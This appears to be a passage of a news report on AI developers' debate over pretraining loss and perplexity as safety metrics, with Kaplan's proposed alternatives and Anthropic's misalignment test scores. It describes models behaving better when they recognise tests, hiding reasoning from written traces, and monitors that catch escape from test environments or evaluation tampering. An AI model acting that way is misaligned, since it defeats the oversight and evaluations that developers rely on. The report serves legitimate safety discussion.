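At first OpenAI was alone in proposing this, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) mentioned no other developer agreeing to it. Microsoft then supported OpenAI's transparency and promised to share its own pretraining progress on a common test set. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on, and said she hoped other companies would publish theirs.

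Anthropic published its own loss chart on 4 December, covering models from the first Claude to its most capable internal model. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shape of its curve with OpenAI's but not the height. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and said he was eager to work on shared measures for slowing AI development.

He wants developers to use three measures instead of a limit on loss alone: a score for the finished model's abilities, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But two of the three require a fine-tuned model, so the developer would get those results later than the loss and would again depend on how well its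 testers could elicit the model's abilities.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining might favour smaller models that are less well aligned. IT之家 reports that larger pretrained models score better in Anthropic's automated tests, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. Kaplan warns that the more capable models are also better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they recognise a test.

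He partly agrees with Pachocki about monitoring. He accepts that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and says that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked to. He still thinks that separate monitoring models can catch specific acts, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if developers make the monitors more capable as the models they monitor improve.
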